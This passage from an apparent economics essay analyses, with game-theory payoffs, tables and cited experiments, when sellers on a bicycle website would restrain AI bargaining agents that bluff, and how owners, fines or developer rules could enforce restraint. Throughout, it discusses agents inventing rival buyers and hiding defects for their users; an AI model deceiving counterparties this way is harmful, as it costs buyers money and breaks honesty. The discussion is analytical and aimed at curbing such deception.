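In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, between 28 and 38 percent of players, depending on the type of help, never used the AI to make an offer, so it is hard to tell what the AI did for those who used it. In the proposed market, the agent does all the bargaining, so every seller uses the version she ends up with. Zhu and colleagues also found that agents affected the offers people made by hand. When players could let the AI play for them, these offers produced about 3.1 points of joint gain per accepted trade, compared with 2.7 when the AI only advised or commented. A seller's results thus depend on her rivals' agents as well as her own, so the researchers have to control both.

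*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) used a similar game with 216 Americans, who each played twice and received their winnings from one of the two games, chosen at random. The researchers then gave AI agents the same starting chips and had them play each other. Both experiments ran on Deliberate Lab, an open-source platform for studies with several players, so software for live groups with random payment already exists.

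No participants in these experiments were asked to price an aggressive agent. The study of parents comes closest because the parents were asked for a price at four levels of use by others, though for a subscription rather than a bargaining agent.

### One setting at a time

Results from a bicycle market would apply to haggling over secondhand goods. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) describe demand for AI agents as derived, meaning that people want an agent for what it gets them, and expect this demand to depend on the industry. Aggression also takes different forms in other markets and harms different people.

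The researchers could offer a real day's work for €100 to one applicant in each group of five, and let aggressive agents exaggerate their principals' experience. Each applicant has a one in five chance, worth €20, whether all five agents are honest or all five exaggerate by the same amount. If having the only agent that exaggerates doubles an applicant's chance, and having the only honest agent halves it, then T is €40, R and P are both €20, and S is €10. In money, the greed gap is twice the fear gap, and restraining everyone is worth nothing. Dilemma and deadlock preferences would then be difficult to tell apart, because the price that separates them would be close to zero for anyone who cared only about the money.

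In advertising auctions, an aggressive agent might bid up space that its firm doesn't want so that rivals use up their budgets. The firms would repeat the auction every day and know fairly precisely what each result was worth. If 70 percent of hagglers and 20 percent of advertisers had assurance preferences, an average of 45 percent would describe neither group.

The experiment should produce separate results for consumers and firms, even in the same setting. A person selling one bicycle can afford to give up €12 on principle, while a firm that forgoes a gain on every sale may fall behind its competitors. An employee answering for a firm may also have little reason to care about a few euros of company money, so the payments should affect the budget the employee manages.

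Firms may also misstate their prices because the results could influence a rule. Suppose a ban on bluffing would cost a firm €10,000 a year. If the firm thinks a false answer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing the ban, that answer is worth €10 to it, more than it would usually lose in the experiment. Such a firm would claim deadlock preferences. A firm that already has restrained agents might instead exaggerate the price it would pay for a rule that binds its rivals.

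Researchers could make this less tempting by recruiting many firms, publishing only totals and running the study before anyone has proposed a rule. If repeated auctions have shown what a firm earns when all agents are restrained and when all are aggressive, researchers can also check its answer by comparing the difference with the price it names for restraining everyone. Personal dislike of bluffing could explain a gap of a few percent, but a firm that would gain €500 a week from restraining everyone and still demands payment to accept it is probably answering with the rule in mind.

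To estimate the share of one type to within four percentage points, researchers need about 600 people in each setting. Recruiting 600 firms would be hard, and with 100 firms, the margin of error would be about ten points.

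## What the answer changes for rules on AI agents

If the owners of the bicycle website ran that experiment, they would know what their sellers wanted but would still have to decide what to do about the bluffing. Ana, Ben and Carl all use aggressive agents, but each would need a different remedy to switch, and some remedies cost much more than others.

### What would make each of them stop

Ana needs to know that her rivals are restrained. Once she does, restraint is worth 6 to her and bluffing 4, so she has no reason to cheat and the owners have nobody to punish. The remaining problem is coordination, as Hammond says of Sen's assurance problem.

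A promise from another seller doesn't give Ana much assurance. Suppose he has the same values as she does and plans to keep bluffing. He still gains if she believes his promise to stop, because bluffing is worth 4 to him against a restrained rival and only 2 against another bluffer. He would therefore make the promise whether or not he meant to keep it. Ana would learn more from somebody who has read the agents' messages, such as the website's owners.

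The owners could check a random sample of agents instead of reading every message, because Ana's choice depends only on how many of her rivals are restrained. In a market of 10,000 sellers, they could check the agents of 200. If 75 percent of those were restrained, the share in the whole market would very probably be between 69 and 81 percent, above Ana's threshold of two-thirds. They could publish the figure every month without naming anyone.

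Ben would learn from the same figure only how many honest sellers he could take customers from. Among restrained rivals, bluffing earns him an extra €20 a week, so he will stop only if he expects to pay at least €20 a week in fines. If the owners check 200 of 10,000 sellers each week, they catch him one week in 50 on average, so the fine has to be at least €1,000. If they check 1,000 sellers, a fine of €200 is enough. Checking fewer sellers means less reading for the owners, but it requires a fine that someone selling secondhand bicycles may be unable to pay.

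An expected penalty of €20 also works only if Ben's rivals are restrained, because when they bluff, he gains €40 a week, before any penalty, by bluffing too. An expected penalty of €30 reduces his payoff from being the only bluffer from €80 to €50, and turns his €20 gain when everyone bluffs into a €10 loss. He then has assurance preferences with a threshold of one half. Only an expected penalty above €40 would restrain him whatever his rivals did.

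Any penalty between €20 and €40 puts Ben in an assurance game, and *Assuring Cooperation* predicts that every new rule will leave people in one. For larger penalties, its argument depends on doubts about the authority itself, which affect officials as well as citizens. According to the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, a legal system needs enough officials who accept its basic rule as binding, and each official wants to be sure that the others do. On the website, an employee may not bother to fine Ben if she expects her colleagues to cancel the fine when he complains.

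The same penalties would restrain Carl, but he would oppose the rule. He might vote against it, ask for an exemption or move to another website. If only a few sellers are like him, the others could pay them to agree. In the invented prices for the proposed experiment, Ana and Ben would each pay €12 to restrain everyone, and Carl would accept €8 to agree. If all the sellers were like Carl, they would have no shared problem for a rule to solve, and the case for a rule would rest on the harm to buyers.

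### A hundred sellers

A real market would probably contain a mixture of types. Suppose it has 100 sellers, some with Ana's values and the rest with Ben's. Each competes with one randomly chosen rival at a time, so the chance of meeting a restrained agent is the share of restrained agents among the other 99. The table shows what Ana can expect if every seller with her values chooses restraint.

| Sellers like Ben | Of these, bound by the owners | Ana's restrained rivals | Value of restraint to Ana | Value of bluffing to Ana | Does restraint last? |
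|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 74 of 99 | 4.0 | 3.5 | yes |
| 40 | 0 | 59 of 99 | 2.8 | 3.2 | no |
| 40 | 10 | 69 of 99 | 3.6 | 3.4 | yes |

With 25 sellers like Ben, restraint lasts without penalties once sellers expect it. Up to eight of the 75 sellers like Ana could lose confidence and start bluffing, and the others would still have reason to hold back. A ninth would bring the share of restrained rivals below two-thirds, and the rest would start bluffing too. Universal bluffing is also an equilibrium in this market, so the owners still have to change what sellers expect. Each seller has to know that 75 of them would welcome restraint and believe that the others know it and will act on it, so a public announcement works better than 100 confidential letters.

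With 40 sellers like Ben, restraint fails even though 60 of the 100 would hold back if enough others did. If those 60 held back together, each would get 2.8, more than the 2 they get when everybody bluffs. But each could get 3.2 by bluffing instead, so they gradually return to bluffing.

Binding ten of the 40 changes this. Eight would be enough to give Ana a reason for restraint, and ten leave room for three sellers to lose confidence. Even the ten gain, earning about €36 a week instead of the €20 they would earn if everybody bluffed. The 30 still free to bluff earn about €62, so every seller like Ben will want to be one of them, and the owners could draw lots to decide who is bound. They would also need a penalty of about €26 a week rather than €20, because some rivals still bluff and Ben gains more by bluffing against those.

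If the owners restrained the other 30, the sellers' combined earnings would rise by about €1,620 a week, or €54 for each seller newly restrained. If checking a seller costs less than €54 a week, the owners should restrain them all. Hammond argues more generally that the best rule may leave some people free not to cooperate. In his example of voting, it is rarely best for everyone to turn out, because beyond some number an extra vote is not worth the effort of casting it.

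All the sellers like Ana have the same threshold here, so restraint is hard to start. Suppose instead that the thresholds of 75 such sellers are spread evenly between zero and two-thirds. If 20 of the 100 agents are restrained, about 22 sellers have thresholds below 20 percent and will choose restraint. A few more will then join them, and so on until all 75 have joined. With 60 such sellers, only 18 would choose restraint from the same starting point, and the number would shrink towards zero. The owners therefore need to know the sellers' thresholds as well as the number of sellers of each type.

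### The cost of guessing wrong

Owners who don't know their sellers' types may pay for inspections and fines when published figures would have been enough, or rely on a voluntary standard that a minority exploits.

Unnecessary enforcement also harms honest sellers. An agent that truthfully mentions another buyer looks much like one that has made him up. If the owners wrongly fine one in a hundred honest sellers €200 each week, honest sellers lose an average of €2 a week. Heavy use of fines may also lead Ana to think the website is full of people like Ben.

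Relying too much on goodwill can cost more. In a market with 40 sellers like Ben, those who keep to a voluntary standard earn about €28 a week while it lasts, and those who break it earn about €56. Once the sellers who kept to it give up, each seller earns €20. If all of them had kept to it, each would have earned €60.

Suppose the owners think there is a chance q that all their sellers are like Ana, and that otherwise 40 are like Ben. With full enforcement, everyone earns 60 − c, where c is the weekly cost per seller of inspections and mistaken fines. With a voluntary standard, assuming that sellers like Ana trust it at first, the average is 60q + 20(1 − q). Enforcement is better if

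c < 40(1 − q)

If the owners think the two markets are equally likely, they should pay up to €20 per seller per week for enforcement. If they are 90 percent sure that all their sellers are like Ana, they should pay up to €4. So cheap enforcement is worth having even for owners who suspect they don't need it, and knowing the types matters most when enforcement is expensive.

The owners could also start with penalties and later lift them. If all the sellers were like Ana, they would by then expect restraint from each other and keep to it without the fines. If 40 were like Ben, the bluffing would return, perhaps within weeks. The owners would learn which kind of market they had from how people acted with their own money at stake. But lost trust may be hard to rebuild, so lifting the penalties in one region first would be safer.

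Even a market of only people like Ana may need more than information. Rousseau's hunters are in an assurance game but abandon the stag because they don't think even a day ahead. *Assuring Cooperation* takes this as evidence that self-interest won't produce cooperation even in simple assurance games. Most people who sell one bicycle will never read a monthly report on honesty, so the owners could make restraint the default setting. Sellers who do read the report would then also know what to expect of the others.

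### Misjudging the other side

No authority can impose fines on countries. Jervis argues in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that, without such an authority, even states content with the status quo struggle to reach goals they know they share. Researchers usually modelled the nuclear arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. If that was right, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could trust the other to disarm.

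Plous (1985), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, tested this assumption by surveying the United States Senate and people standing in for the Soviet political elite, and by reviewing both countries' political declarations. The results suggested what he called a *perceptual dilemma*, in which both sides have assurance preferences but each thinks the other has dilemma preferences. Both sides prefer mutual reductions to any other outcome and want above all to avoid disarming while the other arms, but each believes that the other would most like to be the only one armed.

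Plous (1993) narrowed the claim in *The Nuclear Arms Race*, accepting that American and Soviet preferences had resembled a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War but arguing that the perceptual dilemma now fitted better. For new evidence, he asked members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset to estimate what Soviet and American leaders preferred.

These surveys are suggestive, but they have the weaknesses of other surveys in which answers have no consequences for the respondents. Senators lost nothing by saying that they would most like to see both sides disarm. The people who stood in for Soviet leaders may not have known what those leaders wanted, and Australian and Israeli legislators could only estimate what leaders elsewhere wanted. Two governments that each wanted to be the only one armed might also have described themselves as peaceful and the other as greedy.

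Plous also ran an experiment on how each side should respond to the other, reported in a second paper with the main title *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (1987). It compared matching the other side's moves with cooperating unconditionally at first and then matching them. In 1993 he suggested that a clear, time-limited series of disarmament initiatives could solve a perceptual dilemma.

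On the bicycle website, a group of sellers could restrain their agents for four weeks and publish the messages. Because the end date is fixed, each would lose at most €160, even if everybody else kept bluffing. But Ben could join the group as a trick. If his rivals followed and he then went back to bluffing, he would earn €80 a week instead of €20 and recover his €160 within three weeks. Ana would therefore learn more from what the members did after their rivals followed than from their decision to join.

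In a true perceptual dilemma, publishing people's preferences is itself a remedy. If 75 of 100 sellers are like Ana but each thinks only 30 are, they need to be told the true number. The owners would have to get it from priced choices, because Ben gains by answering an ordinary survey as Ana would.

Publishing the truth can also discourage cooperation. The conditional cooperators in Zürich guessed that their fellow students' cooperation rate was 67 percent when it was 47, so learning the true rate would have made a student with a threshold of one half less willing to cooperate. Publication helps only people who underestimate their rivals' willingness to cooperate. Sellers who know each other only through their agents' bluffs may be more like the superpowers, who were judging an enemy, than the students, who were judging people like themselves, but nobody has measured this.

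### What one developer's rule can do

The company that develops an AI model can also set limits, for example by training the model never to falsely claim to have another buyer, even if its user asks it to. Some models already refuse part of what their users want, as in the tax studies described earlier. Such a rule protects people the agent deals with but doesn't work for. It applies to everyone who uses that developer's model, but not to people who use other developers' models.

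When all the rivals in a market use the same model, its developer in effect chooses for all of them. Hammond discusses a prisoner's dilemma between identical twins who each expect the other to choose as they do, so the only possible outcomes are that both confess or both stay silent. Sellers who share a model with a fixed rule will likewise all act the same way. Even Ben would therefore prefer the developer to choose restraint, because he gets 6 if every seller is restrained and 2 if every seller is aggressive.

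Restraint is harder to establish when rivals use different models. Suppose that in the market with 40 sellers like Ben, one developer supplies 25 of the 100 sellers, ten of them like Ben and 15 like Ana. If its model can't bluff, it binds ten sellers like Ben, as the owners did in the earlier example. The 45 sellers like Ana who use other models then have a reason to choose restraint, provided they expect it of each other. If those 45 bluff instead, the developer's 25 customers face 75 bluffers and earn roughly nothing, while the bluffers earn about €35 a week.

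Even if the others follow, each of the ten sellers like Ben can gain about €26 a week by moving to a developer without the rule. If all ten leave, restraint fails, as it did when nobody was bound. Most of the remaining customers will be people like Ana, and the model can lose its demand, like the restrained agent described earlier.

Ben might stay if the restrained model is good enough in other ways. The more capable model got sellers better prices in Project Deal, so a developer with a clear lead in capability can keep some customers who would rather bluff. The developer loses this advantage when competitors catch up, and Ben may leave sooner if the gains from bluffing are large.

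A rule for all developers would stop Ben from switching. It could also be cheaper to enforce than a rule on sellers, because inspectors could test a few models instead of reading thousands of people's messages. But anyone who can run and modify a model on their own computer could avoid it. The developers may also be in the same position as the sellers. A developer that would keep its rule as long as competitors kept theirs only needs to know that they do, but one that would drop its rule to win customers like Ben needs a penalty.

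### Does it matter which type they are?

Knowing whether sellers are like Ana or like Ben helps the owners decide how much to enforce a ban, for example whether to spend €10 per seller per week on inspections. They can't learn this from a vote, because Ana and Ben would both vote for a ban in a rough market. If software can check every message for a few cents with few mistakes, knowing the types would hardly change what the owners did. It matters more where sellers bargain through private channels that nobody can easily inspect.

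A few people like Ben don't always make enforcement necessary, even if every large market has them. They do in Sen's assurance problem, where a single defector among 100 players is enough to make the others defect. But at a threshold of two-thirds, restraint can survive 32 sellers like Ben. If a lone honest seller risks ruin, as in the earlier example where the threshold was about 0.86, restraint can survive only 14. Even with more sellers like Ben than these limits allow, the owners may need to bind only some of them.

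Some people with dilemma preferences may not need to be bound. Hammond considers people who act as if their choice influenced what others do, even though they don't really believe it does. The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky called this quasi-magical thinking. Someone like this may keep an honest agent in the hope that others will too, although a bluffing agent would get them a better result whatever others did. In Hammond's model, such people can sustain cooperation among themselves only if they make up a large enough share of the population.

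The most serious objection is that the buyers who deal with Ana's and Ben's agents have no agents of their own, and they lose money to invented bidders and hidden defects whatever the sellers prefer. Even if every seller were like Carl and voted against a ban, the buyers would have just as much reason to want one. A legislature can reasonably forbid an agent to hide a cracked frame without asking whether the seller acted from fear or greed. The sellers' preferences would still help the legislature decide how many inspectors to hire.

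Rivals may also agree on restraint that harms outsiders. Sellers who all wanted their agents to stop undercutting each other's prices would be in the same games as Ana and Ben, with the same thresholds and penalties, but buyers would pay more. The prisoners in the original story do better by staying silent, but their silence may keep the police from solving a crime. Before the owners help sellers trust one another, they need to ask whom the restraint would harm. A rule against lying about bicycles helps buyers and hurts sellers who did well by lying.
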